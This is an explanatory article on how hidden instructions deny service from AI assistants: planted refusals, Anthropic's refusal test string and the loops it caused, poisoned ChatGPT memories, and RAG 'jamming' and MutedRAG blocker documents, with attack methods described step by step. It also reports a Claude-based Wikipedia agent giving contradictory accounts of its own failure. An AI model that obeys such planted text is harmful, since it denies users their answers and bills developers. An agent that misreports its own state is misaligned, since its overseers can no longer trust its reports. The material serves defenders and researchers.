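# Denial-of-Service Effects of Hidden Instructions on AI Assistants

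## What a hidden instruction is, and how a model stops, refuses or fails to stop

Language-model assistants read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as web pages, emails, shared documents, source code and the output of software tools. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the assistant's user or developer places instructions in this text. The instructions can make the assistant leak data or take actions the user never asked for. They can also stop it from serving its user, by making it refuse a harmless request or by making it write, reason or call tools for far longer than the task needs. Security researchers call this denial of service, a term they also use for flooding a website with traffic until nobody can reach it.

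In early 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Microsoft's Copilot to refuse to summarise an email, using only text in the email. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists the case in a catalogue of attacks on commercial products, and the original blog post, Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?*, describes the test. Rehberger was one of three recipients of the email, which was mostly a biography of Albert Einstein. Copilot's context includes the user's name, so the email could carry a separate instruction for each recipient. When all three asked Copilot about the email, Rehberger got a greeting from an invented persona. The second recipient got a notice that the message was not for them and that access was denied, and could not read the email through Copilot. The third got a summary that put the University of Washington in Zurich.

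Rehberger left the instructions in plain view to keep the test simple, but noted that an attacker could hide them with tiny or colourless type, or with invisible Unicode characters. Willison (2024), in *3rd March 2024*, described the trick as a new variant of prompt injection that activates only for a chosen person. Microsoft told Rehberger that the issue did not require immediate servicing.

Nothing in that email was dangerous, and Copilot gave no sign of treating it as dangerous. It followed a sentence telling it to turn one reader away. Two years later, tests of Copilot turned up refusals with a different cause. In Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, the Summarize button in Outlook detected a crudely worded injection and declined to summarise the message at all. Permiso, a security company, counts this as the defence working, and against phishing it is.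 The reader still gets no summary, though, and an attacker who wants only that could write an injection clumsy enough for the detector to catch. (The flaw that Microsoft finished patching that month, CVE-2026-26133, was the opposite one: planted text that got through and appeared in the summary as if Copilot had written it.)

### One run of tokens

A model receives the user's request and any outside text, such as an email, in a single sequence. The harness, the software that assembles the model's context, runs its tools and handles its responses, builds this sequence from the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest message and whatever a search or a tool has returned. The sequence consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Special marker tokens label each stretch as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself,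 and developers train models to give text different authority depending on its label. A model may use text from a tool to inform its answer but should not follow instructions in it.

Hidden instructions resemble SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database executed them. Programmers stopped this by adopting parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets a supplied value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models have no equivalent safeguard and that the weakness may never go away completely, because a model does not distinguish data from instructions and there is "only ever 'next token'".

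The role labels affect the model's internal activations, but the style of the text can matter more. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a small classifier to tell from the model's activations which label a passage carried. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b, where it recognized the model's own reasoning by its style, and the labels made little difference. The classifier's average estimate of the probability that this text was reasoning was 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's.

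This confusion also predicts which attacks work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. A planted instruction to refuse, or to keep working, enters the model by the same route as those attacks, so there is little reason to expect the labels to stop it any more reliably.

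Injection often fails. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark for agents, a language-model judge classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, and a rule-based check classified 15.4% that way. Attacks lowered the share of user tasks completed across model families, but a hijacked agent can still do what its user asked. GPT-5 often carried out the planted instruction alongside the requested work, and it finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Denial of service is a separate outcome from obeying the attacker, so a benchmark that scores only obedience does not measure it.

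### How a response ends

A model writes one token at a time. Given the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t_{n+1}=v \mid t_1,\dots,t_n)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The software around the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The response ends when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token, so its length depends on how probable that token is at each step. If the probability were a constant $p$, the average response would be $1/p$ tokens long, and lowering $p$ from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 would make responses ten times as long. In real models the probability is far from constant, but the example shows why an attacker might want to delay the token. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*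 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to attacks on translation systems in 2021 and 2022, in which tiny changes to a sentence delayed the end token and pushed the translation towards its maximum length.

A hidden instruction can also silence a model by making it end its reply early. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), the paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues that introduced indirect prompt injection, tested this on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant. Text in a web page told the assistant to begin every sentence with a special end-of-text marker, and the assistant often returned a list of links with no other text. Empty replies can also occur without an attack. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Stop reasons and fallback*, describes empty responses of two or three tokens, which typically occur because a developer has added text straight after a tool's result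 and the model treats its turn as complete.

If the model does not produce an end token, something else has to stop it. One limit is the output cap, the largest number of tokens a system lets a model produce in one response. A response that reaches the cap is cut off, perhaps halfway through a tool call, in which case the developer has to resend the request with a higher cap. Another limit is the context window, the total amount of text a model can take in and produce. Providers report why a response ended in a field called the stop reason, and Anthropic uses different values for responses that end naturally, reach the output cap or fill the context window.

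Many current models also produce reasoning tokens while working towards an answer. The user often does not see these tokens, but someone still pays for them. Reasoning can run long even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models wrote excessive and repetitive chains of thought on a sum as simple as 2 + 3. If reasoning tokens count towards the output cap, they can use it up before the visible answer begins.

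A model does not remember a conversation from one request to the next, so the harness usually stores the exchange and resends all of it on every turn, including any web page or email the assistant read earlier. If a planted page of 2,000 tokens enters the context at the third request and stays through the twentieth, the model processes it 18 times, or 36,000 tokens in all, and could follow the hidden instruction each time. In the 2023 tests on Bing Chat and on mock applications, the model in most cases kept following the injected instruction for the whole session. Resending can also produce a refusal loop, in which the assistant declines on every turn or retry because the text that causes the refusals is still in the context. Starting a new conversation normally removes that text, unless the assistant has also saved the instruction to long-term memory.

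### Where a non-answer comes from

When an assistant fails to answer, the user may see much the same message whatever the cause. The model may have declined because of its training or followed its developer's instruction to admit ignorance, a filter outside the model may have intervened, or the harness may have stopped the run.

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. A refusal is ordinary text, which the model writes token by token and closes with the ordinary end token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models. They subtracted each model's average internal activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, which gave a direction that tracks refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless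 ones, such as a question about the physical benefits of yoga.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical), but adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. False refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, seem even less uniform. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that the direction for false refusals in Llama-3.1-8B changes with the task and overlaps only partly with the general refusal direction (cosine similarity 0.41 at one middle layer).

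An attacker who plants text in a web page cannot change the model's activations directly, but the text alone may be enough to cause a refusal. Maskey and colleagues studied false refusals that arose when the task was harmless, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment, but the sentence mentioned something alarming. The model refused without being instructed to. Planted text therefore need not be worded as an instruction, unlike the text in the Copilot email, which dictated the reply.

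A **safety filter** is a separate classifier that checks a model's input or output and can cut the response off. In 2023, Bing Chat's filter erased offending answers from the screen while the model was still writing them. When the classifiers in Anthropic's current service stop a response, it carries its own stop reason, with a field naming the policy category. It arrives as a successful web response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. According to Anthropic's guide, retrying on another of the company's models usually gets an answer. A refusal in the model's own words would ordinarily carry the same stop reason as a good answer, the one for a natural end.

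Developers sometimes want a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it lacks evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. To keep the model from making up answers, the developer's prompt commonly tells it to say "I don't know" if the documents do not contain the answer. An attacker can exploit this instruction with a document that makes the evidence look insufficient, causing the model to abstain without raising any safety concern. Some evidence suggests that abstention and safety refusal depend on partly separate mechanisms. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety-related direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported ones.

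In a **harness stop**, the software around the model ends a run that the model would have continued. Rehberger tried to trap ChatGPT in a loop of tool calls and found that OpenAI allowed only ten. By default, Anthropic's service pauses after ten rounds of calls to tools that run on its own servers, and the developer's program can then resume the turn. Other harnesses stop at a time or spending limit. Such stops can make results misleading. In *INFUSE*, the judge counted only 3.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attacked runs as compromised, but this is weak evidence of resistance because a cost cap had cut the runs short.

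### Availability, and who pays for its loss

Information security sorts harms by whether they affect confidentiality (private information stays private), integrity (nobody alters information improperly) or availability (a system works when someone needs it). Rehberger classifies prompt injections the same way and remarks that availability gets the least discussion. In the case of the Einstein email, the altered university was a loss of integrity for one reader, and the denied access was a loss of availability for another. A separate Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, threatened confidentiality because an email could make the assistant gather private data from the inbox and put it in a link for the user to click.

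NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an attack on availability as one that disrupts other people's ability to get "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions. A system can therefore fail the user even when it answers, for example if the answer arrives after twenty minutes of pointless computation.

The definition covers two kinds of failure. In one, the assistant provides too little service: it refuses, abstains, returns an empty reply or loses the use of a tool. In the 2023 experiments on Bing Chat, one page contained an instruction not to use the search function, which often worked, but not consistently. An instruction on another page made the assistant replace the letters of each search query with lookalike characters, so the search returned useless results. The assistant sometimes made up an answer and cited those results anyway. Greshake and colleagues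 classed this as an availability problem because the false answers were a by-product of the broken search, but to a user it would look like a factual error.

In the other family, the assistant does too much computation. Bing Chat was again an early example. A short looping instruction told it to perform a time-consuming task before each reply, and it often timed out without answering. Zhang and colleagues divide such behaviour by what keeps it going. In overthinking, the output stays on the task and would end normally, but contains redundant reasoning or detail. In unbounded drift, the model fails to reach an ending and repeats itself, or agents keep prompting one another. The term "runaway generation" covers both when the output, reasoning or tool use goes far beyond what the task needs. The usual measure is the amplification factor, the number of tokens used with the planted text divided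 by the number used without it. A task that normally takes 800 tokens but takes 12,000 with the planted text has a factor of 15.

A refusal takes little computing, so it mainly harms the user, who doesn't get the summary, search or finished task. The product's developer loses a completed job and may pay for the failed one. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, in its 2025 wording, states that the company bills for output up to the point of refusal. Automatic retries add to the bill.

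The main damage from runaway generation is the bill, which goes to whoever pays by the token. This is often a developer who buys the model's output from a provider and sells a product at a fixed price, but it can also be a user who pays the provider directly. The provider may earn money from the extra tokens, but it has to supply the computing capacity to generate them, and other customers wait longer when capacity runs short. Zhang and colleagues give an example of this strain that involved no attacker. When the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 launched, heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation its reasoning would need saturated the available capacity and disrupted the service.

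Rehberger recommends limiting the length and running time of each query. These limits cap the cost of an attack by ending the run. If a hidden instruction has already used up the allowance, the developer still pays for all of it, and the user gets an incomplete answer or none.

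## A test string that made Claude refuse again and again

Starting with its Claude 4 models, Anthropic ran safety filters on responses while the model was still writing them. If a filter stopped a response, the developer's program was left with the text sent so far, a stop reason of "refusal", and no message to show the user. Developers needed to test that their programs handled this, preferably without writing a dangerous request. By September 2025, Anthropic's documentation included a test string for this purpose, a long code that triggered this kind of refusal whenever a developer sent it as a prompt.

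*The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post by an AI agent that the string had shut down, compares the string to EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can test their scanners. The post notes that the comparison is imperfect because people run EICAR on their own machines, while anyone could leave Anthropic's string where someone else's assistant would read it.

The string worked anywhere in the context, no matter who had put it there. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, credits Austin Parker with the original post on the problem and lists ways the string could get there: a form field that a program copies into its prompt, a document in a RAG system, a log or stack trace returned by a tool, or a message in a group chat. In Frichette's demonstration, Claude stopped as soon as it read a file containing the string. Anthropic had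 documented a second string, for testing how programs handle redacted reasoning, but it did not work reliably when Frichette tried it on several models.

Frichette calls this an integration risk, not a vulnerability in Claude itself, since the trouble starts when a developer lets untrusted text into the prompt. That seems generous to Anthropic. Reading untrusted text is most of what a browsing assistant does, and the company could have accepted the test signal only in a separate part of the request that web page text cannot reach. Anthropic eventually disabled the string. Frichette reports that it no longer triggered refusals as of May 2026, and by 13 May the company had removed it from its documentation page *Streaming refusals*.

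### The loop, turn by turn

Because harnesses resend the stored conversation with every request, a single copy of the string could start a refusal loop. For example, if a user's third question sent an assistant to a web page containing the string before the patch, the assistant could keep refusing the questions that followed.

| Request | What the harness sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Question 1 | Answer |
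| Turn 2 | Turn 1, question 2 | Answer |
| Turn 3 | Turns 1–2, question 3, the page with the string | Refusal |
| Turn 4 | Turns 1–3, question 4 | Refusal |
| Turn 4, retried | Turns 1–3, question 4 | Refusal |
| Turn 4, with turn 3 removed | Turns 1–2, question 4 | Answer |

Question 4 might be about the weather. It fails anyway, because the page from turn 3 travels with it.

Many programs automatically retry a failed request, which is sensible when failures are random. If each attempt fails independently with probability $q$, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $q^k$, so a network fault that affects one request in ten will cause three attempts to fail only once in a thousand times. With the test string in the request, $q$ was 1, so neither retrying nor rewording question 4 helped.

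In 2025, Anthropic said to remove or update "the turn that was refused" before continuing, and warned that refusals would otherwise continue. This is clear at turn 3, when only one turn has been refused. By turn 5, three turns have been refused but only the first contains the string, so a harness that deletes just the latest turn keeps getting refusals. It has to go back to the turn where the refusals began.

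The sample code in Anthropic's current documentation restores service by emptying the whole conversation, so the user also loses turns 1 and 2. Cutting only turn 3 would keep those turns, and replacing the page's text with a short note that the harness removed it would keep question 3 as well. The page itself would still contain the string after any of these repairs, so if the user asked for it again, the harness would fetch the string and the loop would restart. For this reason, Frichette also recommends filtering the string out of documents and tool results before they enter the context. This filter does not help a conversation that already contains the string unless the harness also runs it over the stored history.

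Changing models is a more doubtful remedy. In *Streaming refusals*, Anthropic suggested Haiku 4.5 to developers who got frequent refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1, because Haiku had different usage restrictions. Anthropic now advises developers to retry on another model unless the filter blocked an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, in which case they should change the prompt. Switching makes sense for borderline text that one model's filter blocks and another's allows, but it probably would not have stopped the refusals in a conversation containing the test string, which Frichette describes as affecting Claude models generally.

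The current guide still tells developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, so the loop can still happen even though the string no longer works. Any text that reliably sets off a safety filter could start one, but since the patch, attackers can no longer be certain of causing a refusal. Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, noted while the string still worked that alarming keywords might also cause refusals, but less predictably, because the result depends on policy and context.

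### Keeping Claude off a blog

Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, added the string to every page of a personal site. When Aphyr asked Claude what was on one of the pages, the app paused the chat and reported that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. A reader asking for a summary of a blog post would have seen the same notice, with no hint that the blog's owner had deliberately triggered it.

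The trick did not always work. Even when Claude said it was downloading a page, it was often reading a copy from a cache shared with other users, so a newly added string could take days to have any effect. Aphyr avoided this in testing by asking for addresses that Claude had never seen. Claude also seemed to ignore the string in a page's header or in an ordinary paragraph, and stopped only when the string was inside the HTML tag that marks computer code. One commenter who tried the string on several websites without that tag thought it did not work at all.

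Aphyr did not explain the difference. It may arise because the software that turns a web page into text for Claude drops or alters parts of the page. If so, the rule would apply to that browsing tool and not to files or other harnesses. The string also did nothing to other companies' models. Another commenter, somewhat annoyed that Aphyr had publicised the method, pointed out that a proxy could have defeated it by deleting the string.

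A blog owner has some claim to decide who reads the blog, but other uses of the string were less benign. Frichette notes that malware carrying it had turned up in the wild, and that a customer of an online service could put it in their own session to stop an AI system from checking whether they were following the rules. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a similar case, in which a company asks a model to assess a design document and decide which checks to run on it. If the document has the string in a footer or a pasted log, the model stops before choosing any checks, and no tools run. The record of the stop can look like a normal completion, so a controller that doesn't check for this would file the document as assessed when no one had assessed it. Olejnik recommends marking such a document "assessment incomplete" and sending it through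 another route.

### The Wikipedia talk page

In early March 2026, an AI agent built on Claude, using the account TomWikiAssist, began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who patrol new articles flagged its writing on 6 March. Someone then posted the test string on the account's talk page, a public page where editors leave messages, with the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch".

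According to *The Refusal String Attack*, which the agent wrote, its session died every time its scheduled runner fetched the talk page. An agent's account of its own breakdown is weak evidence, and the operator may have prompted this one. He told the news site 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its time on Wikipedia, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). The agent also contradicted itself in *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a post of 12 March, where it wrote that an editor had posted the string twice and that it "doesn't affect my responses". Gizmodo also reported that the string did not work.

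*TomWikiAssist*, an independent account in The Wikipedian, largely reconciles the two versions. The agent fell silent after the first posting. Less than a week later, the administrator who had blocked the account returned to ask a question, the agent answered at length, and an editor posted the string again. This time the agent kept responding and wrote a complaint about the editor's conduct. The editor searched the public record of changes to the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had altered it between the two postings. If so, the claim "Doesn't affect my responses" would have been true on 12 March but false a week earlier.

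The agent's silence alone is weak evidence, because its account was blocked at about the same time. But blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page, and the code was changed between the two postings, as one would expect if the first had done damage. The agent is the only source for the details of the debugging. Even the name of its harness is uncertain, since the agent called it NanoClaw in its post and The Wikipedian calls it OpenClaw.

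### Why the fault took twelve hours to find

The agent reported that the search took twelve hours. A refused session produced no error message or stack trace, the list of function calls that normally shows where a program failed. The scheduled job ended, which from outside looked the same as a timeout, a rate limit, a wrong setting or an ordinary bug.

Error monitoring would not have helped, because a refusal arrives as a successful response. Anthropic notes that developers looking for refusals in its software kit for building agents used to have to turn on partial streaming and search the raw events by hand, though checking the stop reason is now the simplest method. It is unclear whether this agent's harness used that kit at the time, but its logs did contain one clue, a series of usage policy violations.

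The policy violation misleadingly suggested that the agent had been doing something wrong, so the operator took away its Wikipedia task. This was close to the right fix, since the string was on a Wikipedia talk page. But the sessions kept failing because earlier runs had already saved that page into the runner's context, and each new run loaded it again. The failed fix must have made Wikipedia seem unrelated to the problem and led people to look elsewhere for the cause.

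The string was in two places, so the operator changed the code to replace it before it reached the model, and cleared the runner's saved context. The agent also submitted a change to NanoClaw that would scan every user's web fetch and search results for the string. It mentions fetching pages in a separate process from the one that reasons about them as a further precaution. This helps if the fetching process itself uses a model and fails on the string, because the reasoning process never sees the page. If the fetching process only downloads text and passes it on, the reasoning process still receives the string.

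### A saved memory that blocked every answer

Clearing the context does not help if planted text has reached the assistant's long-term memory, which carries facts about the user and their preferences into new conversations.

Rehberger planted such a memory in ChatGPT in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes a document that got ChatGPT to use its memory tool to save a false preference that the user liked every question to be answered with a notice saying ChatGPT was under maintenance. One version of the document had the preference written one letter per line. The user's only warning was a small "Memory updated" label. ChatGPT then replied to everything with the maintenance notice, in both old and new chats. Deleting the memory or switching memory off restored service.

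ChatGPT treated the instruction as the user's own wish, and no safety filter was involved. Its reply looked like an outage, so a user might simply wait for it to end. OpenAI classed planted memories as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. Rehberger wrote the post partly to dispute that, and it is hard to see a lasting loss of service to a paying user as anything but a security problem.

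It is unclear whether the attack still works, because nobody appears to have published a retest of the maintenance notice. The route it used stayed open for at least another year. In 2025, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* described planting memories through websites that let visitors post, such as blogs with comment sections. ChatGPT read web pages with a separate model that had no access to the user's memories, but Tenable got past this separation. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had patched some of Tenable's findings but that some of the methods still worked on GPT-5.

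Radware's *ZombieAgent* comes closest to the 2024 attack in its effect. In September 2025, the security company reported to OpenAI that a single shared file could write rules into ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT would then carry out the attacker's task before answering any message, even in a new chat. Radware's task was to leak data, but such rules could presumably also have stopped ChatGPT from answering. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025.

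In June 2026 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory system. Previously, ChatGPT added items to a saved list during a conversation in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember something. An attacker could fake such a cue. In the new system, introduced in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process reads many conversations and keeps an updated summary of what matters to the user. One odd instruction in one document might have less influence in this system, although OpenAI does not claim this as a defence. The company also says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when it is likely to improve a response, and a rule to refuse everything is not obviously relevant to a question about dinner. Users can still switch back to the old list where that option is available.

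Tests outside the ChatGPT product suggest that models still store memories they should not. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then checked whether the assistant saved them and whether they changed its behaviour in a later conversation. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, and 15 of 200 injections aimed at agents' actions succeeded. When a separate program managed the memories, the full attack, from planting a memory to its later use, produced the intended behaviour in 41 to 74% of conversational tests.

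A model can notice an attack and still fail to stop it. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 detected a possible injection or questioned whether to store the information in all ten trials, but it still stored the false facts in five.

Someone could therefore probably now plant a memory that blocks an assistant's answers, but the 2024 attack has not been confirmed to work against today's ChatGPT.

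Recovery has also become more complicated. In 2024 the user found one bad item in a list and deleted it. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, tells users who want to remove something to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting only the chat may leave the saved memory in place. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete its source. The summary page doesn't list everything ChatGPT may draw on, so a user could check it and miss the cause.

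Agents that write their own memories can also carry a hidden instruction into later sessions. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in one tool result and followed it through later sessions, each of which began with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieved. All five open-source memory systems they tested were susceptible. Sometimes the system kept retrieving the original entry, which they call persistence. In other cases the agent retrieved the entry, acted on it, and then saved a record of the session that repeated the instruction, which they call propagation. An operator who deletes the original entry may therefore leave copies behind.

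A ChatGPT user who suspects a planted memory can quickly check by opening a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" setting, which ignores memories, custom instructions and plugins. If ChatGPT answers normally only there, one of these is the likely cause, and the user can keep working in temporary chats while looking for it.

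## One planted document that blocks an answer

If an assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a single planted document may block its answer to one question while everything else works as usual. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, named this attack jamming. A business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, and a person with a criminal record might use it to keep the record out of answers about them. Users can't check an "I don't know" against other sources as they could a false answer, and assistants decline often enough that one more case looks normal.

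The attacker in this study can add one document to the database, edit it, ask the assistant questions and read its replies. They cannot see or delete other documents and do not know which models the system uses, but they know the exact wording of the question they want to block. An attacker could plausibly know this when a company uses RAG to fill in standard questionnaires, but this is less likely with a public chatbot.

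### Two jobs for one document

A RAG system finds documents with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector $E(d)$ for every document $d$ in advance. When a question $q$ arrives, it computes $E(q)$ and scores each document, often by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

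The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The system retrieves the $k$ highest-scoring documents, and Shafran and colleagues set $k$ to five.

To block an answer, a planted document must rank among the five that the system retrieves and then make the model decline, even though the other four may well contain the answer. If the system retrieves the planted document for a share $r$ of the target questions, and the document blocks a share $b$ of those, the attack succeeds on a share $r \times b$ of all target questions.

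The first job, getting the document retrieved, is easy. The attacker copies the question to the start of the document, since no other text resembles the question more closely. The test systems retrieved such documents for the copied question more than 97% of the time, and never for any of the other questions.

Shafran and colleagues tried to block the answer by getting the model to give one of three kinds of reply. It would abstain because the documents lacked the information, refuse because an answer might encourage harm, or decline to give false or misleading information. The researchers compared three ways of writing the part of the document meant to trigger these replies.

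The simplest method was an explicit instruction to disregard the other documents and give the chosen reply. Another was to have GPT-4 Turbo write a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to that reply. These passages usually contained no instruction. For a question about who owns a Las Vegas hotel, the model wrote that the ownership was complex and often undisclosed.

The last method was an automated search, which needs no second language model to write the text. It starts from 50 exclamation marks and changes one token at a time. In each round it tries 32 random replacements at one position, asks the target system the question with each version in the database, and keeps the version whose reply comes closest to the one the attacker chose. The result looks like gibberish. The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions to the target system, enough that an operator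 watching the traffic could notice.

### Counting jammed questions

A question counts as jammed if the system answers it before the attacker plants the document but not afterwards. The jamming rate is the number of jammed questions divided by the number the system could originally answer. Suppose a system answers 80 out of 100 questions, and 48 of those 80 get no answer once the blockers are in the database. The jamming rate is 48/80, or 60%. The other 20 questions are excluded because there was no answer for the attacker to block. Counting them as jammed would raise the rate to 68%.

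With one embedding model, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 51 of 100 questions before any attack. Those questions were dropped, so its jamming rates with that embedding model come from only 49 questions.

Similarity to a standard refusal is not a reliable test of whether a reply answers the question. When Shafran and colleagues jammed a question about how many seasons of the series *Goliath* were on Amazon, Llama-2-7B replied at length that the documents did not give the number. The reply's similarity was 0.34 to the intended "I don't know" and 0.78 to the original, correct-looking answer. Embeddings largely capture a text's topic, and the jammed reply was still about *Goliath*. Across all the models, neither similarity score nor any weighted sum of the two reliably separated jammed replies from answers.

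They therefore used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether each reply answered the question, correctly or not, and also searched for the phrase "I don't know". In a manual check of more than a hundred replies, its verdicts matched a human's over 90% of the time. One of its mistakes was on a reply that named Bach as the greatest English composer of the baroque, which is incorrect but does answer the question. With errors of this size, a gap of a few points between two methods is weak evidence of a real difference.

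### What worked in 2024

Shafran and colleagues took 100 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions, with more than 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million web documents. They tested six open models, all now at least two years old. These are the jamming rates on Natural Questions with an embedding model called Contriever:

| Model | Missing information: instruction | Missing information: GPT-4 text | Missing information: search | Safety refusal: instruction | Safety refusal: GPT-4 text | Safety refusal: search |
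|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 47% | 61% | 80% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 87% | 47% | 60% | 61% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 53% | 67% | 47% | 33% | 73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% | 28% | 45% | 82% | 19% | 51% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 11% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 29% | 34% | 21% | 19% | 45% |

Plain instructions worked best when they asked for a reply about missing information, which the system's own prompt already allowed. Instructions to refuse on safety grounds were less reliable, and the search outperformed them on two models. Across both datasets, both embedding models and all three kinds of reply, the search jammed between 28% and 73% of questions.

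GPT-4's passages did worst, and the method's success depends heavily on which model writes them. When Claude 3 Opus wrote the passages instead, the success rate fell by half on average. In one example, both models were asked for a text that would stop the system from answering a question about where a film was shot. GPT-4 wrote that the details were elusive, but Claude wrote a short description of the film and its stars, and the system answered the question.

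A planted document also displaces a genuine one, so some answers might be lost only because the evidence is missing. To test this, Shafran and colleagues retrieved four clean documents instead of five, and at most 10% of the answers were lost. When they planted documents that contained only the question, Vicuna-7B lost no answers, but Llama-2-7B lost 17 to 20%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the blocker's content, although Llama-2-7B seems to be easily disrupted.

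Blockers found by search rarely worked on a different model. They succeeded 0 to 19% of the time when moved between the six open models, and 0 to 13% when moved to eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shafran and colleagues also ran the search directly against three commercial models with ten questions each. It blocked three answers on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They call the results inconclusive, and ten questions are too few to rank the models. Some commercial systems declined harmless questions with no attacker involved. For example, a safety filter on Gemini 1.5 Pro blocked a question about where *Sex and the City* takes place because it classed the question as sexually explicit.

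### A forbidden question inside the document

The instruction method specifies the model's reply. MutedRAG, the attack Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, instead relies on the model's safety training to block the answer. The attacker plants a document that starts with the user's question and then steers the model towards a different one that any safety-trained model should refuse, such as how to build a bomb. If the model takes the second question as its task, it refuses, and a user who asked about a film gets an apology. The attacker can reuse the same forbidden question in many documents, since only the opening has to match what the user asks.

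They tested eight models, all from before 2025, on thousands of questions from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. With one planted document per question and no knowledge of the retrieval system, MutedRAG blocked these shares of answers:

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97.1% | 68.7% | 58.4% |
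| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.7% | 68.6% | 44.8% |
| Gemini (experimental version) | 91.4% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 25.4% | 24.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 64.7% | 32.5% | 25.7% |

With GPT-4, the rate is more than two thirds lower on Natural Questions and MS MARCO than on HotpotQA. Retrieval explains little of this difference, which comes mainly from $b$ in $r \times b$. Even when the system retrieved the planted document, GPT-4 failed to answer only 26.8% of questions on Natural Questions and 30.4% on MS MARCO.

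The attack may have worked better on HotpotQA because the competing evidence was weaker. Before the attack, the test system could not answer 43% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 13% in each of the other datasets. The HotpotQA answers it did give may therefore have had less support, making them easier for a distraction to block. Suo and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that GPT-4 and Gemini resisted better because they paid more attention to the user's question, but the attack still succeeded 91% of the time against Gemini on HotpotQA.

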